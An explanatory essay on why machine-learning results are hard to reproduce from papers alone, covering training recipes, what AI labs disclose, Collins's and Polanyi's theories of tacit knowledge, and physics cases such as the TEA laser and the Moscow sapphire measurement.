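# Tacit knowledge and the limits of replicating machine-learning research from papers

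## What it takes to reproduce a machine-learning result

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers report their results in papers, which are supposed to let other people get the same results. But a competent laboratory may fail to reproduce a model from a paper describing how it was trained. The paper may omit a setting, the dataset may be private, or the laboratory may not have enough money for computers. The laboratory may also lack tacit knowledge, which is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact but that nobody has put, or perhaps could put, into words, formulas or diagrams.

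Whether papers are enough to reproduce a result affects how long a leading company can keep its lead. If they are enough, a company that publishes its methods keeps its lead only until a follower has read the paper, written the code and trained the model, and a company that keeps its methods secret loses its lead as soon as a competitor publishes. If reproduction also takes know-how that spreads only through people, a lead may last well beyond publication. At least one developer acts as though some of this know-how could leak through its own product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added automatic filters that block or divert requests for help with building frontier language models, such as help with pre-training pipelines or the infrastructure for training across many machines. The company said it was worried that it might speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards.

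### How a model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Given the beginning of a text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation the function has, how wide they are and how they connect. Training adjusts the function's parameters, which are millions to trillions of numbers that start out random.

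For that the developer needs data and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The training program takes a batch of text, works out in which direction each parameter should move to lower the loss, moves it slightly and goes on to the next batch. In its simplest form the step is

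$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training. Setting it too high makes the loss diverge, and setting it too low wastes compute. Batch size and the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training are also hyperparameters. Theory gives some guidance, but teams mostly find good values by trying them on smaller models.

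Pre-training applies this procedure to a huge amount of general text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning using worked examples, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. Finally, the developer evaluates the model by scoring it on standard tests. This also involves choices, since the wording of a question can change the score.

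The final training run may be a small part of the cost of a model. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for hyperparameter searches, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The figures come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Only one other company, Writer, gave a cost, and its split looks quite different, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development, but two companies are too few to generalise from.

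### Four tasks that go by one name

People use "reproduce" for tasks of very different difficulty. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on the subject in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* and found that the term covered eight distinct topics. To understand the role of tacit knowledge, it helps to sort the tasks by what the second team starts with and what it has to achieve.

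The easiest way to reproduce a result is for a second team to rerun the original code on the original data. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, reserves the word "reproducibility" for this. The numbers may differ slightly, because training starts from random values and different chips round differently. Rerunning takes little understanding of the method, so a successful rerun is almost no evidence of whether the paper alone contains enough information to reproduce the result.

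Reimplementation is writing new code from the paper's description, without the authors' code. It takes a lot of labour, which is probably why, as Raff and colleagues observe, few people have studied it. Edward Raff, the survey's first author, had earlier tried it on 255 papers. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) report in *Position*, a paper arguing for stronger checks on published results, that he succeeded with 63.5% of them, where success meant confirming at least three quarters of a paper's claims. When the original authors helped, the rate was 85%. One would expect this gap if contact with authors conveys something the text does not, although authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

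According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), when authors share less, their result is harder to reproduce, but the finding is more general if someone succeeds. If a method still works after someone rewrites all the code from the text alone, it does not depend on a quirk in one program.

Replicating a large-model result means obtaining it again by the same method and at the original size. To do this, a second team needs the data, the compute and the engineering to keep thousands of chips busy. The team can write correct code, test it on a small model and still not know whether a run a thousand times larger will stay stable.

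Emulation means trying to reach the same capability without having to copy the original method. The second team might use other data or another architecture, or train on the first model's outputs. It may take nothing from the paper except the knowledge that the capability is achievable. Emulation decides commercial and strategic leads, because customers and governments care what a model can do and hardly at all whether its maker followed someone else's method. A rival may catch up even after failing to replicate a paper, so catching up does not show that the paper was complete.

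### An invented recipe, line by line

Suppose a team trains a small language model and keeps a full record of what it did. Some of that record goes into the paper, and some goes into the code, if the team releases any.

| Line of the record | Where an outsider would find it |
|---|---|
| 24 layers of width 2,048, about 1.3 billion parameters | Paper |
| 30 billion tokens of web text, minus duplicates and low-quality pages | Paper |
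| "Low-quality" means a score under 0.6 from a small classifier | Data-processing code |
| A cut-off of 0.5 let through too many shopping pages | Nowhere |
| Peak learning rate 0.0003, batches of 500,000 tokens, 60,000 steps | Paper |
| At a learning rate of 0.0006 the loss blew up after 9,000 steps | Nowhere |
| One sensitive calculation uses 32-bit numbers, the rest 16-bit | Training code |
| The loss jumped at step 41,000; the team went back to step 40,000 and skipped 200 batches | Nowhere, or a sentence in a long technical report |
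| 61% on a reading test, with five worked examples in the prompt | Paper |
| The exact wording of that prompt | Evaluation code |

A rival with only the paper has four of the ten lines. It can build something that looks right, but it will have to choose its own cut-off, may lose a run to the 16-bit calculation, and could spend a week discovering that 0.0006 is too high. By the rule of thumb above, a run of this size takes about $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly a week's work for a single data-centre chip of Nvidia's H100 class, so the rival can make every mistake once and start again. It couldn't do that with a run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

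Oderinwale (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Libraries*, compares the two sorts of knowledge to a recipe and a chef. The recipe lists ingredients and instructions, while the chef adjusts for taste, freshness and timing. Oderinwale wants to prevent the loss of failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, which stay in notebooks, emails and memory. Much of that is merely unwritten, and any line in the table fits in a sentence, including those an outsider could not find anywhere. It would be harder to write down how the engineer on duty at step 41,000 knew that the training loss would not settle by itself. Whether that knowledge is tacit in a strict sense depends on distinctions that are not in the table.

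### What laboratories disclose now

An ordinary conference paper explains an idea and gives the architecture, the main hyperparameters and the test results. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that, because of page limits, some details appear only in the code. The code may also differ from the paper's description or lack steps that the authors used to get their best scores. Some authors release no code, some release the trained parameters (the "weights") with code for running the model, and some also release the training code. An outsider can rerun the training only in the last case.

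Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to go through the papers and code repositories of five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. By their counts, about 39% of the roughly 18,000 papers accepted in 2025 came with training code, and about a fifth with weights. The share with training code fell at all five conferences compared with the previous edition. It fell from 47% to 36% at NeurIPS, from 46% to 35% at ICCV, which meets every other year, and by only a point, to 39%, at ICML. They read this as a reversal after years of improvement. Part of the drop may be due to timing, because ICCV and NeurIPS met in October and December, and the researchers were gathering data in January 2026, when some authors may not yet have uploaded their code.

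Companies also have a competitive reason to withhold code. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that if a paper contains enough for someone to reimplement the work, withholding the code gains the company only a little time over competitors, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. But whether a paper contains enough depends on who is reading it. A strong team might succeed after six months of trial and error where a weak one would fail, and six months may be all the company wanted. The remedy Hicsonmez and colleagues propose is for reviewers to check training logs and recompute reported scores, which would catch false numbers without showing anyone how to train the model.

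Companies have largely stopped publishing ordinary research papers for their most capable commercial models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces this change at OpenAI. GPT-3 came with a long research paper. The GPT-4 technical report described capabilities and safety work, but OpenAI withheld the architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Later models have come with system cards (documents mainly about testing and risk), launch posts and web pages.

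Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 300 pages, but the section on training data and process takes up about half a page. According to that section, Anthropic trained the model on a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic data, which it deduplicated and filtered, and then did "substantial post-training". The section gives no layer count, token count or learning rate.

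The European Union's AI Act has led to a second kind of document, a public summary of training content, but it gives the size of the training data only in broad bands. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest of three bands. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra reports more than a million hours of audio, and a competitor would have guessed both answers without the summaries.

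These cases are typical of the largest developers. The index by Wan and colleagues includes 34 criteria about what goes into a model, such as its data, compute, training stages and code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three. IBM satisfied all 34 and was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that outsiders could use to train its model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the same pattern in a wider group. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came without training code and four came with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size.

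Developers may withhold knowledge for reasons other than its value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes withhold information to protect trade secrets, but Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their data whether or not a competitor could use the information. They also take IBM's score as a sign that how much a company discloses is largely its own choice.

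Open weights do not fill the gap either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let anyone download the parameters of the flagship models that Wan and colleagues assessed, yet the three companies averaged 30 on the full index of 100 questions. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was trained to reason at length before it answers, but little is known about the kind of data that gave it its skill in mathematics and coding, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Anyone who downloads R1 can run it, adapt it or train another model on its answers, all of which helps with emulation. But a team that wants to repeat DeepSeek's training still has to work out what to train on.

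## Tacit, concealed and merely unwritten knowledge

If someone asked the engineer in the invented example how she knew, at step 41,000, that the loss would not settle by itself, she might point at the curve and say it looked wrong. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory of knowledge on cases like this. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot explain how.

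*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay on later work in Polanyi's line, points out that the claim is ambiguous. It could mean that people cannot tell everything they know at any one moment, or that some of what they know could never be put into words. The difference matters to anyone copying a training run. If the engineer has never tried to describe what she looks for, a patient interviewer could get a usable manual out of her. If no description would do, a rival has to hire her, send someone to work beside her, or train models until its own people develop the same judgment.

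### Collins's two classifications

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) listed five kinds of knowledge that a visitor to a laboratory can pick up but a reader of its papers may miss. He had studied physicists trying to copy a laser and a measurement on sapphire crystals. The machine-learning examples in the last column are not his.

| Kind | Why a reader misses it | Example in machine learning |
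|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The researchers keep a trick to themselves, or the journal has no room for it | A learning rate that the paper omits |
| Mismatched salience | Any number of things could matter, and the two teams attend to different ones | One team never mentions how it shuffles its data, and the other never asks |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point, demonstrate or let the learner feel it | What a loss curve looks like when a run is in trouble |
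| Unrecognised | The researchers do something that matters without knowing that it matters | An initialisation (the random starting values of the parameters) that a team took from older code and never tested |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as they form sentences in their native language | Sensing which small experiment to trust |

The last kind has a double name because philosophers disagree about it. Some expect science to explain all such abilities through the physics and chemistry of the brain, while others think that abilities like language are social and can never be explained that way. Collins did not need to settle the disagreement, since for now nobody can explain these abilities.

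There is also a dispute over whether unrecognised knowledge is knowledge. Some laser builders copied a short wire from a working design without knowing that its length mattered, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that in such a case nobody seems to have known anything about the wire. That may be right philosophically, but it makes no difference to replication, because a team working from the text may still fail to build a working laser when a team copying the design would succeed.

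Collins described four ways in which difficult procedures become routine. People who work together notice what they had failed to tell each other, and can then share concealed, mismatched and ostensive knowledge. As the science improves, researchers learn why an unrecognised habit worked and can then write it down. A skill may also spread from person to person until most of a field has it, even though no one can explain it in words. Finally, someone may package the procedure in a "turnkey" device that works without the skill. Machine learning depends heavily on such packaging. In the invented recipe, one sensitive calculation needed 32-bit numbers, but users of a software library that picks the number format automatically don't need to know that. Codification means turning unwritten knowledge into text, code or tools that others can use.

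Collins later replaced the five kinds with three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins writes that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to human bodies and brains, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society and sharing its judgements. For example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins holds that people can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but cannot make the collective kind explicit "as far as we can foresee".

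It may seem odd to say that balancing can be made explicit. But Polanyi himself gave a formula for it: a rider tilting by an angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$ has to steer into a curve of radius

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

No person can ride a bicycle by working out how to balance it, but a robot with fast enough reactions might, and Collins thinks this makes balancing less tacit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how a human rider knows how to balance. That seems right about the rider, but Collins's usage is more convenient for questions of replication, because someone who can build the robot can reproduce the balancing without the rider.

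By this division, an omitted learning rate is plainly relational. Reading a loss curve is closest to somatic, since it takes a trained eye, and choosing which experiment to believe is at least partly collective, since it depends on what the field accepts as a fair comparison. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) turns the three categories into formal definitions for AI agents that reproduce papers. In practice, the categories are hard to separate. Collins observes that they usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them, because the remedy is always contact with a person who knows. So when a visit fixes a failed replication, that alone does not show whether the missing piece was a deep skill or a number nobody had mentioned.

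### Is it only costly to write down?

Some economists suspect that supposedly tacit knowledge is nearly always knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. As Kimble reconstructs the argument in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they distinguish knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge that they could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting", the same phrase Collins used about concealed knowledge as a topic for philosophers.

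They argue that much of what others call tacit is merely unarticulated. A group may never have written its procedures down because nobody has disagreed about them. Or it may have a written source, called a codebook, that its members know so well they never open it, leading an observer to conclude wrongly that the group relies on unspoken skill. For example, a paper might leave out its optimiser settings because all its readers use the same library defaults. Whether people write down the rest depends on the costs and benefits.

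Codifying knowledge is probably expensive in machine learning. Kimble notes that people need a shared vocabulary before they can write a new codebook, that disagreements add to the expense, and that upkeep is worst when the activity is new and still changing. A manual for training large models would go out of date with each change of architecture or chip. Competitors can also imitate knowledge more easily once it is explicit.

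In the main reply, *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) argue that Cowan and colleagues fail to distinguish knowledge about the world from skill, and that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it. Kimble adds Paul Duguid's objection that a codebook is useless to someone who does not know how to read it, and if the instructions are in a second codebook, the reader must know how to read that one too. By 2007 the debate seemed to have reached an impasse, according to Balconi, Pozzali and Viale in *The “codification debate” revisited*.

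The two sides disagree less about replication than they seem to, because both accept that a follower with only the paper lacks some of the necessary knowledge. They differ on whether that knowledge could be written down with enough money and effort. If it could, a leak of documents and code could transfer all of a leader's know-how at once.

### What researchers have since managed to write down

Of the examples in the table, the learning rate is trivial to write down, but the inherited initialisation took more work. Developers of language models commonly draw the starting values of the parameters from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a convention that spread from one widely used codebase. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, tested this convention on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *OLMoE* (2024) reports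 that few earlier papers on such models mentioned their initialisation. The researchers compared the usual curve with one that had its extreme values cut off. The two runs looked alike until around 450 billion tokens, when the model with the usual initialisation started to diverge. A team that stopped the comparison at 100 billion tokens would have concluded that the choice did not matter.

The predecessor of the institute's next model had used a more elaborate scheme from earlier work, which gave later layers smaller starting values. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the researchers tested that scheme and instead drew the starting values from a plain bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. This was one of several changes that made training steadier, although the plain curve had failed on the mixture-of-experts model until the researchers cut off its extremes. In both cases a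 habit that teams had passed along in code was documented in a paper, as the sceptical economists would predict, but the discovery took a long training run in one case and a series of experiments in the other.

Some of what experienced researchers know about reading a loss curve has been published. While training the predecessor of OLMo 2, the team saw spikes in the loss and, more often, in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly a batch of text pushes on the parameters. Spikes in the gradient norm often came before spikes in the loss, and the norm also rose slowly over the whole run. The team found that many of the troublesome batches contained long runs of repeated text, so they wrote a filter that drops any document in which a short sequence repeats 32 times or more. But the same text might cause a spike in one run and none after the team reshuffled the data. The filter removed many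 spikes but not all, and an experienced person still has to decide what to do about the rest.

Choosing which small experiment to trust has proved the hardest skill to codify. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, has a standard value of 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the value giving the lowest pre-training loss can be higher, depending on how the model is trained. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that much higher values were needed when models went through the same limited data many times: 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. A team that left weight decay untuned could wrongly conclude that larger models do worse when data is scarce. This problem is now explicit knowledge, but someone first had to suspect weight decay rather than any of several dozen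 other settings, and reading about it helps only a little in working out which setting to suspect next.

### Is running code a complete description?

The sceptics have a stronger case with software than with lasers or bread. A training program fixes every operation the computer performs, so a team that shares its code, data and random seeds has provided everything needed to repeat the run on the same machines, apart from small differences in rounding.

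Having the whole apparatus is not always enough, however. Polanyi recalled watching an imported machine for blowing lamp bulbs fail for a year in Hungary to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked in Germany. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on *What's So Great About Tacit Knowledge?* (2006), an Organizations and Markets blog post that is less enthusiastic about tacit knowledge. The anecdote is suggestive at best, since the glass or the gas supply might also have differed.

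The computer scientist Peter Naur describes a closer precedent in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One group had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second group wanted to extend the language slightly and run the compiler on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first. The documentation discussed at length the facilities the second group should have used, but in several major cases the group instead proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

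Naur concluded that programmers hold a "theory" of their program that its text does not contain. They can explain how its parts correspond to the world outside, why each part is as it is, and how best to change it when the demands change. Changing it well depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur thought such resemblances could not be reduced to rules, just as the likeness of faces could not. His evidence is a handful of cases from practice. In the compiler case, the second group finished its compiler, but the missing theory made later changes worse.

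A rival laboratory would also want to make changes. Suppose it obtains a leading laboratory's entire repository, including configuration files, logs of past runs and all the data, but hires none of the people. The rival has a different cluster of chips and wants to train a model ten times larger on a new dataset.

For small models, the different cluster may matter least. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) repeated the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on AMD chips, with slight changes to the batch size, the data mixture and other parts of the recipe. The scores were relatively robust to these changes and to the new hardware and software. The researchers were repeating their own work, so the test is little evidence of how a stranger would fare, but a recipe that tolerates such changes does not take much skill to follow. A run across many thousands of chips could be more sensitive to them.

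Scale causes more trouble. The OLMo 2 researchers found that larger models had more frequent spikes, and that a passage of text could upset a larger model while leaving a smaller one trained on the same data unharmed. The old logs would therefore give the rival false comfort. It could measure some of the danger in advance, using a test from the same work. The researchers pass a few documents through an untrained model and compute

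$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n_{\text{layers}}}\log\frac{\lVert v' \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the averaged signals at the first and last layers. A $\lambda$ near zero means that signals neither explode nor fade. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, they grow about fivefold over 32 layers, which may be tolerable, and about 25-fold over 64. The formula codifies some of what an experienced engineer worries about when making a model deeper. It does not cover spikes that come from the data.

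Settings that made no difference with the old dataset may matter with the new one. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares what nine open training codebases do by default when a program reaches the end of its data and starts again. Two keep the order fixed, four reshuffle, and three repack the text into new sequences. Their defaults for this and related settings often differ from what the researchers found to work best. If the leader had so much data that it never repeated any, its code would still contain such a default, with no sign that it was untested. Remedies may not carry over either. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes loss spikes from which the models did not recover. Starting from smaller random values, a remedy in earlier language models, did not help. More weight decay only delayed the spikes, and a much lower learning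 rate prevented them but made the final loss worse. Models with fewer than ten layers had no spikes, so small tests on shallow models would have missed the problem. The researchers eventually reduced the spikes by changing the architecture and retuning the optimiser.

Little knowledge therefore stays concealed after the handover. The rival can read every setting and would lack only what never reached the files, such as the reasons for abandoning an approach. Those reasons are part of negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of which plausible methods do not work. Unrecognised knowledge passes to the rival inside the code. Since the leader is also unaware of it, it gives the leader no advantage when conditions change, and both may get the same unpleasant surprise.

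Mismatched salience remains a problem, because the rival sees thousands of settings without knowing which ones the leader's engineers would check first. The rival also still lacks ostensive knowledge, because it has not watched this system fail, although it could learn something from saved loss curves. It can make up the difference with its own experiments, if it can afford to run them at full size.

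Uncognised knowledge, the kind Collins thinks hardest to put into words, also survives, but it may protect the leader less than one would expect. In the sapphire study, he found no sign that such knowledge had passed between the two groups of physicists, because both already shared the broad "language of science". A rival with experienced machine-learning researchers likewise shares most of the field's sense of what makes a fair comparison or a believable result. It would lack whatever judgement the leader's staff had formed on their own unpublished runs, and reading the logs of those runs only partly replaces the experience of having to decide whether to stop them midway.

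## The TEA laser and other replications in physics

Collins developed his categories of tacit knowledge by visiting laboratories where physicists were trying to copy each other's apparatus, starting with the TEA laser. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how people in Britain learned to build the laser from people in Canada, and he met nobody who had learned by reading alone.

The laser makes a useful test because it was small and cheap. A laboratory that fails to reproduce a very large AI model may just lack money or computers. A TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for the kinds of mirrors and instruments any laser laboratory would have, and several fitted in one room. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

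### How the laser worked and who wanted one

A gas laser of this type needs an electric discharge to pump energy into the gas. Raising the gas pressure gives a more powerful beam, but it also makes the discharge likely to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. At the start of 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to work above about half an atmosphere. The "transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser" soon became known as the TEA laser. Origin's physicists used electrical pulses too short for an arc to build up, and they sent the pulses across the beam rather than along it, which kept the voltage manageable. They had run a simple version, the "pin-bar" laser, early in 1968 and a more elaborate "double-discharge" version by that autumn, but both remained secret for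 two years.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories and five were university departments. He found them by snowball sampling, asking each laboratory for the names of others. This method might miss a team that had built its laser from the journals without talking to anyone, so Collins also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four, and the citation search one, all of which he already knew about.

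That is reassuring, but only up to a point. Suppose each check had the same chance of catching an isolated laboratory as it had of catching one of the seven, and that the checks were independent. All three would then miss such a laboratory with probability

$$\frac{4}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{6}{7}\approx 0.21,$$

or about one time in five. Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories and later at the five in North America that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

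### Why the papers were not enough

A journal rejected Origin's first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting, and most British physicists heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A proper article followed in June. By the time Collins wrote, about thirteen papers citing it were appearing each quarter, yet nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. One British group, which had entered the field too late for his sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of somebody else's working laser, but gave up when they could not work out why it failed.

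A middleman could not pass on the skill either. Twice, people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that succeeded in teaching another had a working laser.

One cause of failure was the length of a wire. As Collins explained much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the laser had a big, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, and a lead that connected it to the top electrode. Any wire has some inductance, a resistance to rapid changes in current, and a longer wire has more. When a capacitor $C$ discharges through an inductance $L$, the pulse lasts roughly

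$$t \approx \pi\sqrt{LC},$$

so a lead with four times the inductance makes the pulse twice as long, and the design depended on short pulses. A circuit diagram shows the lead as a line and gives no length. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser had seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode in a complicated metal frame, and they built a frame too.

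At first, even the experts did not understand the problem well enough to write "keep this lead short" on the diagram. A spokesman for Origin told Collins that he had needed his earlier experience to see that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought quite insignificant. The physicist at Origin who had "four theories" of how the double-discharge laser worked, all contradicting each other, could hardly have written complete instructions.

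One model of the double-discharge laser used electrodes with a special curved shape. The laboratory that passed on the design supplied correct and complete equations for the curve, but also gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another cut the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked well. Nobody had told the first British laboratory how little the accuracy mattered. Collins estimated that a conversation with the laboratory that had used a file would have saved it about six months and £2,000, as much as the laser itself might cost.

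### Answering only the questions that visitors asked

The British laboratories were competing, so that conversation did not take place. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, and nearly everybody told Collins that their laboratory was open to anyone. But hosts might show a visitor only part of the apparatus. They might also answer every question but volunteer nothing, which works well against a visitor who doesn't know what to ask. One physicist said he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit to this tactic only by pressing them on technical details.

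The exception was the British defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead of the universities that it had nothing to fear from them, and it became the main source of help for the rest of the country. In eight of the 15 possible pairs among the other six laboratories, the two laboratories did not know of each other's interest in the laser. They made no contact even after Collins told them.

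He mapped the transfers of information that laboratories had actually used to build their early lasers. Of the twelve links, six grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, five rested on direct or indirect acquaintance, and only one began with a letter to a stranger. In one of the links based on acquaintance, a physicist in the laboratory that wanted help had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked in another department of the laboratory that gave it. Four of the twelve transfers involved somebody moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. In the other eight, visits and telephone calls were enough, sometimes after several failures. A laboratory with the right contacts could therefore usually acquire the skill without hiring anyone.

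The secrecy also makes the main finding harder to interpret. Collins had no doubt that authors wrote the early articles almost solely to claim priority, and a member of Origin told him that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". If authors left details out on purpose, we can infer little from a reader's failure about whether anyone could have written the skill down. In 2021, however, Collins recalled that the journals had contained "very good information" about how to build the laser, which makes the failures look more mysterious than they did in 1974.

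Two footnotes in the 1974 paper contain evidence to the contrary. In one, Collins mentions that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double-discharge laser, although the simpler pin-bar design seems not to have occurred to them. If he was counting from the autumn of 1968, both had a working laser long before Origin published anything. Strong laboratories could apparently develop the laser on their own, and do so sooner than if they had waited for an invitation.

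The other footnote is about a later article with scale drawings, photographs, electrode coordinates, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group was trying to build a laser from it. The group had telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out. By then two Canadian firms were also manufacturing the laser, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

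### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The study in which Collins set out his five kinds of tacit knowledge concerns a measurement on sapphire. Physicists who wanted to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, needed mirrors made of something that rings for a long time when struck, because such a material produces less noise at the frequencies they care about. The quality factor, $Q$, measures this. For a crystal that rings at frequency $f$ and takes a time $\tau$ to fade to about 37% of its starting amplitude,

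$$Q = \pi f \tau.$$

About 20 years earlier, a group at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. No laboratory outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. At 40,000 vibrations a second, typical of the small crystals in these experiments, the ringing takes about 53 minutes to fade that far with the Russian value and less than seven with the best Western one.

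In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high $Q$. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without getting a $Q$ above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists still believed him because they had watched him work, and each time he predicted that a change would make things worse, it did. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week of very long days they measured a $Q$ above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

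The Glasgow physicists learned several things from Checkhov. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any friction between thread and crystal drains energy and lowers the reading. Checkhov used very fine silk where Glasgow had used piano wire. He greased it with lard, or by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the last method but found that only some of them had the right sort of skin, and their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease". Checkhov also saved time on exploratory runs by using a poorer vacuum. Most importantly, he kept making tiny adjustments for days after the Glasgow group would have accepted the reading.

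Some of this was already in print in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, which mentioned that a fatty film was important and gave pork fat as an example. Readers could not tell from the book how much fat to use, or that it made the difference between success and failure. Collins attributes this to the lack of any vocabulary for exact amounts of grease, though a sceptic might object that nobody had tried weighing it.

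Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for "at least some" of the 20 years, but there were other causes. During and after the Cold War, Western physicists had few contacts in Russia. Some distrusted the result, and others suspected that the Russians had special crystals from military work, an idea the Russians did nothing to dispel. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire.

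Collins also suggested that authors report how hard an experiment was, which would have helped Glasgow. In his made-up example, the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who has failed 30 times would know from such a note that this is no reason to stop, although the note would not tell them what to do. Machine-learning researchers could easily do the same, since their computers already log every run.

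### The experimenters' regress

It is easy to tell whether a TEA laser works, because its infrared beam can make the laboratory wall smoke. In 1972, while studying people who were building gravitational-wave detectors, Collins realised that he had no such test for a detector. The physicist Joseph Weber had reported detecting waves, but others had not confirmed it. A good detector should register waves if they are strong enough to detect, and nothing if they are not. Physicists need a good detector to find out which result is correct, but they need to know the correct result to tell whether a detector is good. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. It arises when the disputed result is the one that would normally show whether the experiment was done properly.

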